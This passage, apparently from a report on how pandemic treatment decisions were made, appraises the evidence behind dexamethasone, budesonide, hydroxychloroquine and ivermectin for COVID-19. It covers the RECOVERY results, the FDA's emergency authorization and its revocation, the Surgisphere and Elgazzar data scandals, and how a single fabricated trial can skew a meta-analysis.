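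When the preprint appeared, it carried medRxiv's standard notice that the research "should not be used to guide clinical practice", but NHS hospitals had already been using the findings to guide treatment for six days. The team promised in *Effect of Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19* to give qualified researchers access to the trial data within three months of the last patient completing follow-up. This would allow later checks, but it would come too late for doctors treating patients on ventilators in June.

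The argument against waiting is that more patients would have died. In the UK the immediate number was probably modest, because the first wave was fading. BBC Science Focus reported in *Low-cost steroid dexamethasone a 'major breakthrough' in cutting COVID-19 deaths* that COVID-19 patients occupied 395 mechanical ventilator beds on 12 June. If none of those patients had been taking a steroid and all were suitable for one, treating them would have prevented about 48 deaths. Waiting a month for the journal would also have denied the drug to new patients, to the larger number of patients on oxygen, and to people in countries where the epidemic was still growing.

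Acting early carried little risk. Doctors knew the drug's side effects well, hospitals already had it in stock, and the NHS could withdraw its advice with another alert. NHS doctors can also prescribe a suitable existing medicine for a new purpose. If the finding had been wrong, some patients would have taken an ineffective or mildly harmful drug for a few days. The main danger was that doctors would go beyond the result, for instance by giving the drug to patients who did not need oxygen or by raising the dose. RECOVERY later found that 20 mg a day led to more deaths than the standard 6 mg among patients who had low blood oxygen but did not need help from a ventilator.

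The investigators could have met most of the objection by posting the preprint with the press release. But they were right to announce the result before a journal had reviewed it, and the NHS was right to act on it. The six-day wait for the preprint is harder to defend, although it did no obvious damage.

### RAPID C-19

The UK also had a standing system for appraising drugs quickly, the Research to Access Pathway for Investigational Drugs (RAPID C-19). NHS England set it up with the MHRA; the National Institute for Health and Care Research, which funds research; and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments are effective and good value for the NHS. Members also came from health bodies in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and from the health department's taskforce on treatments.

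Arthur describes how the process began with horizon scanning, a continuous search for promising treatments. NICE coordinated the search, using information on trials in the UK and abroad, and briefed an oversight group that met regularly. The group considered how strongly the evidence suggested a benefit. It kept watching if the signal was weak and more trials were under way. When the signal was strong, NHS England drafted a policy on which patients should receive the drug. The chief medical officer then approved the policy for the whole UK, and an alert went out to hospitals.

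NICE normally takes an average of 91 weeks to produce guidance on a treatment. RAPID C-19 saved time partly by not considering cost, and NHS England aimed to finish an urgent policy in six days, including three to review the evidence and two for an expert panel. By June 2022, RAPID C-19 had considered briefings on 76 potential treatments.

Much of the group's value lay in rejecting treatments or making them wait. It monitored ivermectin for almost two years without recommending it outside trials. It waited for RECOVERY's results on convalescent plasma, the blood plasma of people who had recovered. The trial found no significant benefit, and an alert in March 2021 advised hospitals against using it. American doctors had by then given plasma to more than 100,000 patients outside a randomized trial, according to Horby. In April 2022, all but one of the RAPID C-19 members voted that there was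 too little evidence to offer Evusheld, an antibody treatment meant to prevent infection, although the United States had authorized it for emergency use the previous December.

RAPID C-19 probably played little part in the adoption of dexamethasone. The group was already meeting by May 2020, so it may have discussed steroids in advance, but the alert went out on the day of the announcement, which left no time for a six-day appraisal. Arthur credits RECOVERY with the dexamethasone finding and uses other drugs to illustrate the group's decisions. The group also had less to do, because dexamethasone needed neither a new license nor a purchasing deal with a manufacturer. The trial's own safeguards therefore had to provide most of the scrutiny that RAPID C-19 gave later treatments.

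### Budesonide, a recommendation that did not last

Advice based on a large British trial did not always last. PRINCIPLE, another of the three national priority trials, tested treatments for people who were ill at home. In April 2021, after its early results, a UK alert told doctors they could consider inhaled budesonide, a steroid widely used for asthma, for older patients and others at higher risk. That December, UK guidance restricted the use of budesonide for COVID-19 to clinical trials.

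PRINCIPLE was also a randomized platform trial, so randomization alone cannot explain why the dexamethasone recommendation lasted and the budesonide one did not. A more likely reason is that the trials measured different outcomes. PRINCIPLE's early case for budesonide depended mainly on how soon patients said they had recovered. The patients knew whether they had been given an inhaler, which may have led some to report feeling better sooner. The evidence that budesonide prevented hospital admissions or deaths was less certain.

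The April alert was suitably cautious, since it allowed doctors to use budesonide but did not make it standard treatment. Changing the advice also carried fairly little risk, because the drug was familiar and patients took it for a short time. Still, some early results from good trials are safer to act on than others, and a minister who had concluded from dexamethasone that large British trials could simply be trusted would have been too confident about budesonide.

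### The 22,000 lives and the inquiry's findings

In March 2021, NHS England estimated that dexamethasone had saved 22,000 lives in the UK and a million worldwide. Arthur later qualified these figures, stating that they were "roughly estimated" by extrapolating from a published model, covered July 2020 to March 2021, and counted lives that the trial had "contributed to saving". Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* of April 2026 repeated both numbers as estimates but did not mention the extrapolation.

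The UK estimate of 22,000 lives saved looks too high. For a mix of patients on oxygen and ventilators like RECOVERY's, the trial's age-adjusted results imply about one death prevented for every 17 people treated, so saving 22,000 lives would mean treating about 375,000 people. Since about a quarter of the trial's patients needed no oxygen, that implies close to 500,000 hospital admissions, which is probably more than the UK had for COVID-19 in those nine months. The true number of lives saved was very likely in the thousands, but any figure is an estimate because nobody knows which patients would have died without the drug.

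Hallett's broader findings on treatments do not depend on the exact number. She called dexamethasone arguably the most important treatment of the pandemic and credited the country's research infrastructure, rapid approval of trials and specialist taskforces. She was more critical of access to antiviral drugs outside hospital, where some people were confused about whether they qualified. Her recommendations included a panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee preparations for the next pandemic, and better access for regulators to up-to-date patient data from across the UK.

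She also warned against letting the country's research capacity decline. According to the RECOVERY trial's summary of her report, the trial drew on one of eight "hibernated" studies, which the government's research funder had commissioned after the 2009 flu pandemic and kept ready for the next one. Horby says the funders have since largely stood down the trial platforms built during COVID-19 and asked RECOVERY to return its unspent money, even though the team had proposed using it to study flu. The trial now tests treatments for flu and pneumonia with money from Flu Lab, a private organization.

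## Hydroxychloroquine: an authorization granted on weak evidence and revoked

Hydroxychloroquine, like dexamethasone, was a cheap drug that doctors had used for decades. They prescribed it for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. A paper in a peer-reviewed journal supported its use against COVID-19, whereas dexamethasone had no such paper when the NHS adopted it. The hydroxychloroquine paper covered 36 patients in southern France, and its main result depended heavily on which patients the researchers counted.

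### The French study

Gautret, Lagier and colleagues (2020), in *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19*, described patients at a Marseille hospital institute who took 600 mg of hydroxychloroquine a day. Patients were not randomly assigned to treatment. The comparison group consisted of Marseille patients who refused the drug or could not safely take it, and patients at other hospitals in the region. Six of the treated patients also took azithromycin, an antibiotic. The main outcome was whether a nasal swab tested negative for the virus on the sixth day, which is only an indirect sign of recovery.

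On that day, 14 of 20 treated patients tested negative, compared with 2 of 16 controls. All six patients on both drugs tested negative. The team had calculated that it needed 48 patients, but it called these early results "so significant and evident" that it had to share them, and it recommended both drugs for COVID-19 patients.

Twenty-six patients had started hydroxychloroquine, but the team left out six whose treatment ended early: three went to intensive care, one died, one left the hospital and one stopped because of nausea. Comparing deaths and transfers to intensive care instead of swab results would have shown four among the 26 treated patients and none among the 16 controls. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the drug.

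Researchers usually count everyone who started a treatment, because patients who stop are often doing badly. Intson, Kumar and colleagues (2020) applied this principle to the patients who had taken hydroxychloroquine without azithromycin in *An independent appraisal and re-analysis of hydroxychloroquine treatment trial for COVID-19*. The second row below does the same for all 26 treated patients, assuming the six who dropped out were still infected. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the drug had no effect.

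| Patients counted on day 6 | Negative on hydroxychloroquine | Negative among controls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 14 of 20 (70%) | 2 of 16 (13%) | 0.001 |
| All 26 treated patients | 14 of 26 (54%) | 2 of 16 (13%) | 0.01 |
| Hydroxychloroquine alone, dropouts restored | 9 of 20 (45%) | 2 of 16 (13%) | 0.07 |
| Hydroxychloroquine alone, tested patients only | 7 of 13 (54%) | 2 of 11 (18%) | 0.10 |

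Adding the dropouts back into the analysis weakens the combined result but does not eliminate it. For hydroxychloroquine alone, the difference is no longer statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The study had no group on azithromycin alone, so it could not show which drug, if either, had cleared the virus.

The last row matters because the team counted five controls with no test on day 6 as still infected, but counted a treated patient with no test that day as clear. If the five untested controls had been negative and the six dropouts positive, 14 of 26 treated patients (54%) and 7 of 16 controls (44%) would have been clear. Those assumptions are extreme, but they show how much the finding depended on 11 people.

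Another reanalysis, in *Therapeutic Options for Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, left out patients who had no symptoms or had been ill for more than eight days. Among those who remained, only 2 of 10 patients on hydroxychloroquine alone and none of 7 controls tested negative. On 27 March, the Marseille team reported on 80 patients who had taken both drugs, 83% of whom tested negative by day 7. The study had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how many would have cleared the virus without the drugs.

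Intson and colleagues still thought the original data, from 36 patients, were promising enough to justify larger trials, and a sample that small could not support a much stronger conclusion.

The *International Journal of Antimicrobial Agents* received the paper on 16 March, accepted it the next day and posted it online on 20 March. Jean-Marc Rolain, a co-author, was the journal's editor-in-chief, but according to a note in the article, another editor handled the review and he had no part in it. In early April, the scientific society that co-owns the journal said the article did not meet its expected standard, but for the two weeks before that, politicians and doctors had been able to describe the finding as peer reviewed.

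### The authorization

US President Donald Trump endorsed the drug at a press conference on 19 March. Lenzer's *Covid-19* quotes him as saying it showed "tremendous promise". According to BioPharma Dive, a trade publication, he also wrongly described it as approved. Two days later, he promoted its use with azithromycin on Twitter and named the journal that had published the French team's study.

On 28 March, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which develops and buys drugs for US health emergencies, asked the FDA for an emergency use authorization. The FDA granted it the same day for both hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, an older, related drug. The law requires only that it be "reasonable to believe" that a product may be effective, that its likely benefits outweigh its risks and that no adequate approved alternative is available.

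The authorization letter, the FDA's *Request for Emergency Use Authorization For Use of Chloroquine Phosphate or Hydroxychloroquine* (2020), cited very little evidence. It noted that several countries recommended the drugs for hospital patients based on "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data in case series". In-vitro data come from laboratory cultures, and a case series describes patients without a proper comparison group.

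In a memorandum that June, the FDA (2020) gave a fuller list of what it had relied on: laboratory studies, foreign treatment guidelines, a brief report on 100 patients in China with an unspecified control group, and the 20 treated patients in the French paper. It had assumed that reducing the amount of virus would probably also help patients recover.

The authorization was fairly narrow. It covered drugs from the national stockpile, and only for adults and adolescents who weighed at least 50 kg, were hospitalized with COVID-19 and could not join a trial. American doctors could already prescribe commercially supplied hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, and many did, which made it harder to supply trials and patients with other illnesses. Easing that shortage was a better reason for the authorization than the evidence that the drug worked. But many doctors and patients probably took the authorization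 as a sign that the FDA thought the treatment was worth trying.

Rick Bright, the BARDA director who signed the request, later alleged that political appointees had pressed for much wider access and that he had accepted a hospital-only authorization as a compromise. BioCentury's *Documents show minimal data supported FDA’s authorization of malaria drugs for COVID-19* (2020) reports that the FDA's internal review, released after a lawsuit by BuzzFeed News, did not address his allegations. The review emphasized the need for controlled trials. The timing makes political pressure plausible, but the agency might have authorized the drug without it, because the legal standard was low and many doctors were already using the drug.

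### Warnings without a comparison group

On 24 April, the FDA warned against using either drug for COVID-19 outside a hospital or a trial, because of the risk of abnormal heart rhythms. By 6 May, its staff had found 109 reports of serious heart problems among COVID-19 patients who had taken them, 25 of them fatal. In 75 of the cases, the patient was also taking azithromycin, as the French team had recommended. Azithromycin, like the other two drugs, can delay the heart's electrical recovery between beats.

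The agency could not calculate how common these problems were because nobody knew how many people had taken the drugs. It also could not confidently attribute the deaths to the drugs, since COVID-19 itself can be fatal. Only five of all the cases its staff identified, cardiac or otherwise, mentioned the emergency authorization, so most of the reported harm seems to have come from ordinary prescribing.

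The authorization produced almost no useful evidence about whether the drug worked. By 22 May, the stockpile had sent states and local authorities about 2.4 million week-long courses of hydroxychloroquine. Doctors were supposed to report each patient's outcome, but by 26 May BARDA had outcomes for only 1,763 patients. Of those on hydroxychloroquine, 31.7% had died, but without a comparison group this figure can't show whether the drug helped or harmed them.

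### Surgisphere

On 22 May, The Lancet published a paper that seemed to settle the question against hydroxychloroquine. It reported an analysis of the records of about 96,000 COVID-19 patients at 671 hospitals on six continents. According to the paper, 18.0% of patients who took hydroxychloroquine without an antibiotic such as azithromycin died in the hospital, compared with 9.3% of those who took none of the drugs studied. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and similar factors, it estimated that the drug raised the risk of death by about a third.

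The records came from Surgisphere, a small American company run by one of the authors, the surgeon Sapan Desai. Neither the journal's reviewers nor the other three authors had checked the underlying data.

Governments and health agencies reacted to the Lancet paper within days. On 25 May, the WHO said it had paused the hydroxychloroquine part of Solidarity, its international treatment trial. France had allowed hospitals to give the drug to COVID-19 patients since late March, against the advice of people who wanted it used only in trials. The health minister then asked the public health council to review that policy. The council advised against using the drug outside trials, and the government withdrew its permission on 27 May. The French medicines regulator also suspended recruitment to trials, which were the best way to test the paper's findings.

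RECOVERY responded better. Its independent monitoring committee compared deaths among the trial's own patients, found no reason to stop, and let recruitment continue. The committee had less data than Surgisphere claimed to have, but its data came from real patients who had been randomly assigned to treatments.

Outside scientists found problems with the paper almost immediately. It reported 73 deaths in Australian hospitals by 21 April, when Australia had officially recorded only 67 in total. Surgisphere said it had misclassified an Asian hospital as Australian. On 28 May, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter organized by James Watson, a statistician at the Bangkok research unit that ran the COPCOV trial. The letter pointed out other oddities, including suspiciously similar patients on different continents, and asked for the data.

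The three authors from outside the company then commissioned an independent audit. Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, saying this would breach its agreements with hospitals. The three retracted the paper on 4 June, 13 days after publication, because they could no longer vouch for the data. On the same day, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper based on Surgisphere's records. The WHO had already resumed its trial on 3 June.

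France's decision to stop using the drug in hospitals turned out to be right, though it was based partly on data that nobody could verify. Pausing the trials was much harder to defend. A credible warning of extra deaths does call for a quick safety check, and the WHO's pause lasted only nine days, but in the RECOVERY trial a monitoring committee made this check without interrupting recruitment.

### The cost to COPCOV

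COPCOV tested whether hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine could prevent COVID-19 in people likely to encounter it, mainly health workers. White, whose team ran the trial, told the inquiry that it became the world's largest study of a drug to prevent the disease. The team originally planned to enrol at least 40,000 participants. The trial had only just opened in British hospitals when the MHRA asked the team to stop recruiting after the Lancet paper.

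The regulator let COPCOV resume recruitment only at the end of June, more than three weeks after the retraction. Part of the delay was due to RECOVERY's finding that the drug did not help hospital patients, which raised new doubts about other trials. But preventing infection is a different use from treating seriously ill patients, and usually involves a different dose. By the time COPCOV resumed, the first wave had subsided in the UK and the drug had a bad reputation.

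COPCOV enrolled 4,652 people and published its results in 2024. Symptomatic COVID-19 was 15% less common in the group taking the drug (95% confidence interval for the risk ratio, 0.72 to 1.00), so the drug may have offered modest protection or almost none. A trial close to the planned size would probably have settled the question, and an answer in 2020 could have helped health workers who were waiting for a vaccine. The pause came at a very bad time, but it was not the only reason for the shortfall. Vaccines later gave people less reason to join.

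### RECOVERY's answer and the revocation

On 5 June, RECOVERY's investigators announced that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths among hospital patients. Five days later, they sent the FDA a letter with their preliminary figures, with follow-up complete for just over 80% of patients. Of the 1,542 patients assigned to the drug, 25.7% had died, compared with 23.5% of the 3,132 on usual care.

The final count was 421 deaths among 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine (27.0%) and 790 among 3,155 on usual care (25.0%). The rate ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.23. This result made a reduction in deaths of more than about 3% very unlikely, though it did not prove that the drug was harmful. The preliminary ratio had been 1.11, so a regulator that acted on the early figures would have reached the same conclusion.

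The FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June, 79 days after granting it, citing the RECOVERY results as persuasive evidence that the drug did not benefit hospital patients. It also cited a randomized trial of 150 patients in which hydroxychloroquine had not helped to clear the virus, and continuing reports of heart problems. FDA staff had also assessed the Surgisphere paper, but after it was retracted they left it out of the revocation memorandum.

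The FDA also revoked the authorization because it had misjudged the laboratory evidence. Laboratory studies had measured how much of the drug was needed in the liquid around infected cells to stop the virus. Researchers compared this with the total amount that builds up in the lungs and concluded that ordinary doses would be enough. FDA pharmacologists pointed out in May that the researchers should have compared it with the free drug outside the cells. By that measure, the authorized doses were far too low, and doses high enough to work would have been toxic. The laboratory papers had been available in March, so the agency could have caught the error before it authorized the drug.

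This sequence is a problem for the view that journal review separates reliable evidence from unreliable evidence. A peer-reviewed paper helped justify the authorization, and preliminary figures from the RECOVERY trial, which no journal had reviewed, helped end it. Five of the eight studies of viral clearance that the FDA considered in June were preprints. RECOVERY's figures were more reliable because the trial randomly assigned thousands of patients and measured deaths.

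Supporters of the drug objected that RECOVERY used too high a dose and treated people too late. The objection about dose is weaker, because ORCHID, an American placebo-controlled trial, gave hospital patients a lower dose and also found no benefit. Timing does limit what RECOVERY showed, since it did not test people at home. White, who helped design RECOVERY's dose, also says antivirals work best soon after symptoms begin. A separate trial in people recently exposed to the virus found no significant protection, although most participants reported their own symptoms and few had a laboratory test.

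### Was early use defensible?

In March 2020, doctors had no proven treatment for a disease that was killing many of their patients. Hydroxychloroquine was familiar, cheap and easy to make, and it had shown some activity against the virus in the laboratory. If it worked, each week of delay would mean more deaths. Much the same argument justified giving patients dexamethasone on the day of a press release.

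Unlike hydroxychloroquine, dexamethasone was already supported by a large randomized trial. Without such a trial, "no alternative" is a weak argument, because usual care is an alternative to a drug that may do nothing or cause harm. Hydroxychloroquine's long safety record was also less reassuring than it sounded. The FDA acknowledged in its letter that researchers had studied the drug's safety only for approved uses, while hospital patients with COVID-19 were often older and seriously ill, and many were also taking azithromycin.

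Increased demand for both drugs also caused problems for people with lupus, for whom hydroxychloroquine is a proven long-term treatment. The Congressional Research Service (2020) reported in May that this demand had put the drugs on the FDA's shortage list. Publicity about hydroxychloroquine had helped to create the shortage, though the stockpile release may have eased it. The FDA also prioritized its review of generic versions and allowed pharmacists to prepare the drug for individual patients.

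The effect on research is harder to measure. The authorization applied only to patients who could not join a trial, and the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Revocation of the Emergency Use Authorization* (2020) says this reflected its preference for trials. But the rule relied on busy doctors to look for a trial first. By mid-June, the ORCHID trial had enrolled just over 400 patients, while the stockpile had sent out 2.4 million treatment courses. Some of those courses went unused and many hospitals had no trial nearby, so the gap does not show how many patients the authorization diverted from trials. Ole Søgaard, a Danish infectious-disease physician quoted in *Controversial COVID study that promoted unproven treatment retracted after four-year saga*, thinks the French study partly sidetracked and slowed the development of other treatments.

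In early April, by contrast, the UK's chief medical officers strongly discouraged doctors from using unproven treatments outside trials. The RECOVERY trial assigned hydroxychloroquine to about one in three patients in its comparison of the drug with usual care. Those patients got the early access that the drug's defenders wanted, and the trial produced a result by June. Given how little the US government knew in March, sending much of its stockpile to hospitals that agreed to randomize patients would have been a much better use of the drug than distributing it under the authorization.

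### The French paper's retraction

The journal retracted the French paper on 17 December 2024, more than four and a half years after publishing it. Fortune (2024) described the paper as the study that had introduced hydroxychloroquine to the world as a potential cure. The journal's publisher, Elsevier, and the society that co-owns the journal had investigated the paper with an outside adviser.

The retraction notice for *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19* gave several grounds. The journal could not confirm that the team had ethical approval before enrolling its first patients. The approvals dated from 5 and 6 March, and the article gave the start of recruitment only as "early March". One author told the investigators that it began on 6 March. The study period ended on 16 March, so any patient with six days of follow-up must have joined by 10 March, which would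 have left the team five days to recruit them all. The journal could not establish whether this had happened, or whether the treated patients and the controls were comparable.

It also concluded that azithromycin was probably not part of standard care at the time, so the team should have obtained patients' informed consent to receive it. Three authors had asked to have their names removed because of concerns about how the paper presented and interpreted its results. One of them, Valérie Giordanengo, said the laboratory in Nice had followed national recommendations for reading the virus tests, but that she believed the one in Marseille had not. All the treated patients were in Marseille and some of the controls were in Nice, so a difference between laboratories could have looked like an effect of the drug.

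Five other authors, including Philippe Gautret, disputed the retraction. The corresponding author did not reply to the journal by its deadline. The published reasons for the retraction did not specifically mention the six patients the team had left out, although the paper had reported in March 2020 what happened to each of them.

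## Ivermectin: national treatment policy built on fraudulent and flawed studies

Doctors have long used ivermectin, a cheap antiparasitic drug, to treat scabies, river blindness and intestinal worms. In May 2020, Peru recommended it for COVID-19 and Bolivia began handing it out. Much of the case for these policies came from a preprint based on records from Surgisphere, the company that also supplied the data for the hydroxychloroquine paper that The Lancet soon retracted. After the preprint disappeared, supporters turned to an Egyptian trial, whose data file proved to contain dozens of duplicated patient records.

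### Adoption in Peru and Bolivia

In early April 2020, Australian researchers reported that ivermectin stopped the coronavirus from multiplying in laboratory cells. Halving the virus's growth took a concentration more than 35 times the peak that a standard dose produces in the blood, so the usual dose might be far too low, as with hydroxychloroquine. White explains that laboratory tests are good for ruling out inactive drugs but an uncertain guide to what will work in patients. The result was a good reason to start trials, but it gave little idea of what ordinary tablets would do.

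The Surgisphere preprint seemed to provide the missing evidence from patients. *Ivermectin and COVID-19* (Chaccour, Brew and García-Basteiro, 2020) describes two versions posted on the preprint server SSRN. The first, from 6 April, covered patients on ventilators up to 1 March. Three of the 52 who had taken ivermectin were supposedly in African hospitals, although Africa had only two confirmed cases of COVID-19 by then. The second, from 19 April, compared 704 hospital patients who had taken a single dose of ivermectin with 704 who had not. It reported that 1.4% of the treated patients died, compared with 8.5% of the others, and that 7.3% needed a ventilator, compared with 21.3%.

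An official could have found reasons to doubt these figures without seeing the data. In Spain, only about 9% of hospital patients with COVID-19 had needed intensive care at all, less than half the share of untreated patients who supposedly needed a ventilator. The dates were also odd, because all the patients had a diagnosis by the end of March, which means many of the 704 must have taken ivermectin before the Australian team published its result. By 28 May, readers had downloaded the preprint more than 15,000 times.

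Peru's health ministry added ivermectin to its treatment guidelines on 8 May. Its resolutions on COVID-19 drugs did not make clear how it had justified each decision, so it is hard to establish exactly what evidence it relied on. Offord reports in *Surgisphere Sows Confusion About Another Unproven COVID-19 Drug* that Latin American governments cited the Surgisphere preprint when they recommended the drug. Chaccour and colleagues describe a less direct link in Peru, where a white paper calling for the ministry to adopt ivermectin cited the preprint, and the ministry recommended the drug soon afterwards. The ministry admitted that evidence was lacking and asked doctors to obtain patients' informed consent.

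Local advocates also relied on their own experience. *COVID-19. Ivermectina como primera acción terapéutica* (Aguirre Chang, 2020), first dated 2 May, reported that every patient treated with ivermectin had improved within 48 hours. Without a comparison group, this was weak evidence that the drug worked, because most people with COVID-19 recover anyway. A later revision noted that the Surgisphere preprint had disappeared in June but still recommended ivermectin as a first-line treatment.

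Bolivian authorities distributed 350,000 doses of ivermectin in the city of Trinidad, and Paraguay had to restrict sales after demand surged. In Peru, a black market developed, and some people in the Amazonian city of Iquitos received injections of ivermectin made for animals.

At the ministry's request, Peru's National Institute of Health (INS) reviewed the evidence on ivermectin for hospital patients. INS's *Ivermectina como tratamiento en pacientes hospitalizados con COVID-19* (2020), dated 6 July, found one study, an unreviewed observational comparison of 280 patients, and rated the certainty of its evidence as very low. The WHO's regional office had already warned against the drug in June. The ministry did not withdraw its recommendation for hospital patients until 12 October, three months after the INS report, when it also withdrew those for hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin.

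### The Elgazzar preprint

On 13 November 2020, Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and five colleagues posted a preprint on the server Research Square. It described a randomized trial of ivermectin as a treatment for 400 patients, half of them severely ill, and as a preventive for 200 other people. They reported that two of the 200 patients on ivermectin had died, compared with 24 of the 200 on standard care. Few drugs for any infection reduce deaths that much. The preprint came too late to influence Peru's or Bolivia's original decisions, but it gave advocates elsewhere a large randomized trial to cite. Pierre Kory, an American doctor, referred to it in testimony to a US Senate committee that December.

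Jack Lawrence, a medical student, investigated the paper the following year. In Grftr News' *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?*, he reported that its introduction was largely copied from other sources. The paper linked to a password-protected data file on a paid website. Lawrence bought a subscription and guessed the password, 1234.

The file showed four deaths among severely ill patients on ivermectin, while the paper reported two. Among mildly or moderately ill patients on standard care, the file showed none, while the paper reported four. The researchers said they started the trial on 8 June 2020, but nearly half of the recorded deaths came before that date. In the severe group, every patient on standard care was in intensive care, while those on ivermectin were split between intensive care and ordinary wards, a difference that random assignment would almost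 never produce.

Lawrence asked Nick Brown, a specialist in finding errors in numerical data, to examine the file. Brown's blog post, *Some problems in the dataset of a large study of Ivermectin* (steamtraen, 2021), identified about 19 copied patients among the mildly or moderately ill controls and about 60 among the severely ill ones. Whole blocks of records repeated the same symptoms and test results, down to the misspelling "coguh". In many places, the copies differed by a letter or a digit, which makes an accidental paste unlikely. The file also listed one patient as recovering on 31 June, a date that does not exist.

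Research Square withdrew the preprint on 14 July 2021, a day after Grftr News contacted it. Elgazzar denied the accusations and complained that he was given no chance to respond. The file may not have been the one his team analyzed, which would explain some of the mismatches. But the team had presented it as the study's data and did not answer Grftr News's questions.

The file had been available since late December 2020, so the copied patients went unnoticed for more than six months. Grftr News also reports that in January 2021 South Africa's health department had judged the paper to be at high risk of bias because it left out so many details. That was enough for the department to decide, without proof of fraud, that the trial was a poor basis for treatment.

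### How one trial distorts a meta-analysis

The Elgazzar preprint did much of its damage through meta-analyses. In the simplest method of pooling trials, each one's weight is *w* = 1/SE², where SE is the standard error of the logarithm of its risk ratio. The pooled result is then:

log(pooled ratio) = Σ(*w* × log(risk ratio)) ÷ Σ*w*

Trials with more deaths usually have smaller standard errors and therefore get more weight, whether or not the deaths were counted honestly.

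If two honest trials each assign 500 patients to a drug and 500 to usual care, and 20 patients die in every group, each trial has a risk ratio of 1 and a weight of about 10.4. Their pooled ratio is 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.54. A fabricated trial of the same size, with 8 deaths on the drug and 40 on usual care, has a ratio of 0.20 and a weight of about 6.8. When it is added, the honest trials contribute nothing to the weighted sum of logarithms, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The pooled logarithm is therefore (6.8 × −1.61) ÷ 27.7, or about −0.40, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.67, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.97. With about a quarter of the total weight, the fabricated trial makes the drug appear to prevent a third of deaths, and the result is statistically significant.

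Many researchers instead use a random-effects model, which allows for real differences between trials by adding the same extra variance to each one. In this example, a standard version gives a ratio of 0.60 and an interval of 0.23 to 1.58. The estimate moves even further toward the fabricated result, but readers can at least see from the much wider interval that the trials' results conflict.

In July 2021, Andrew Hill, a pharmacologist at the University of Liverpool, and his team published a peer-reviewed meta-analysis that included the Elgazzar trial and found 56% fewer deaths on ivermectin. The editor who had invited the paper recalled in a 2022 post on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s blog site that Hill had repeatedly received assurances that the data were sound. Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin meta-analysis to be retracted, revised, say authors* (2021) reproduced the journal's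 notice that Hill's team would replace the paper with a version excluding the withdrawn Elgazzar trial.

The new version, *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), reported the results as the team removed the weaker trials in stages. The first row below comes from the original paper, so it may cover slightly different trials from the other rows.

| Trials included | Risk ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
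|---|---|---|
| Original analysis | 0.44 | 0.25 to 0.77 |
| Without the potentially fraudulent trial | 0.62 | 0.39 to 0.99 |
| Also without trials at high risk of bias | 0.90 | 0.57 to 1.42 |
| Also without trials with some concerns | 0.96 | 0.56 to 1.66 |

Supporters of ivermectin replied that a benefit remained without Elgazzar, and the second row supports this, but only barely. The remaining benefit depended on badly run trials, so exposing the apparent fraud solved only part of the problem. The last row shows that the better trials published by then could not support a treatment policy. It doesn't prove that the drug is useless, since its interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm.

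The evidence on prevention was no stronger. *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19* (Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2022) found four randomized trials and rated one as potentially fraudulent, two as having a high risk of bias and one as raising some concerns.

Some reviewers had been more selective from the start. Alberta Health Services notes that a July 2021 review by Cochrane, which specializes in appraising medical evidence, left out the Elgazzar trial and found no reliable support for using ivermectin outside well-designed trials. *Translational stewardship in pandemic therapeutics* reports that Lawrence, Brown and other investigators argued that the affair had exposed the danger of pooling summary figures from unreliable studies. Asking for patient-level data would be slower and might exclude honest researchers who could not share theirs, but the delay would have been worthwhile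 for a drug that governments were giving to whole cities.

### Mexico City's kits

National or local governments in at least eight Latin American countries distributed COVID-19 treatment kits. At the end of December 2020, Mexico City began giving kits containing ivermectin to people who tested positive. In May 2021, city officials and their colleagues posted a preprint on SocArXiv, a social science server, claiming that people who received a kit were 52% to 76% less likely to go to hospital.

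The study was observational, and people with and without kits may have fallen ill at different times. Senior officials of the government that ran the program co-wrote it. They had access to good records but also an obvious interest in showing that the policy worked.

SocArXiv withdrew the paper in February 2022, after it had been available for about nine months. This was the first time the server had used its power to withdraw a paper. Its managers said that the paper promoted an unproven treatment, that the city had apparently given people the drug without proper consent, and that the authors had not properly disclosed their conflicts of interest. They also said medical research was outside the server's scope, which was a reason to reject the paper in May 2021.

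### The large randomized trials

Three large platform trials tested ivermectin in people who were ill at home, the group in which supporters said it would work best. One of them, ACTIV-6, tested two different doses.

| Trial | Patients compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| TOGETHER, Brazil (2022) | 1,358 | 14.7% on ivermectin and 16.3% on placebo went to hospital or spent over six hours in emergency care; risk ratio 0.90 (0.70 to 1.16) |
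| ACTIV-6, United States, three-day course (2022) | 1,591 | Median recovery time of 12 days on ivermectin and 13 on placebo |
| ACTIV-6, higher dose for six days (2023) | 1,206 | Median recovery time of 11 days in both groups |
| PRINCIPLE, United Kingdom (2024) | 5,413 | Recovery about two days sooner on ivermectin; no clear difference in hospital admissions or deaths |

The PRINCIPLE trial provides the best evidence that ivermectin helped at all. But patients reported their own recovery and there was no placebo, as in the trial's budesonide study. The benefit was also smaller than the minimum the investigators had set in advance as worthwhile. ACTIV-6, which used a placebo, found no clear benefit at either dose.

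A later meta-analysis of 40 randomized trials, *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, found no significant effect on deaths or recovery time. Without the trials at high risk of bias, the risk ratio for death was 0.93, with an interval of 0.74 to 1.18. A modest benefit is still possible, but the interval rules out anything close to Elgazzar's claim.

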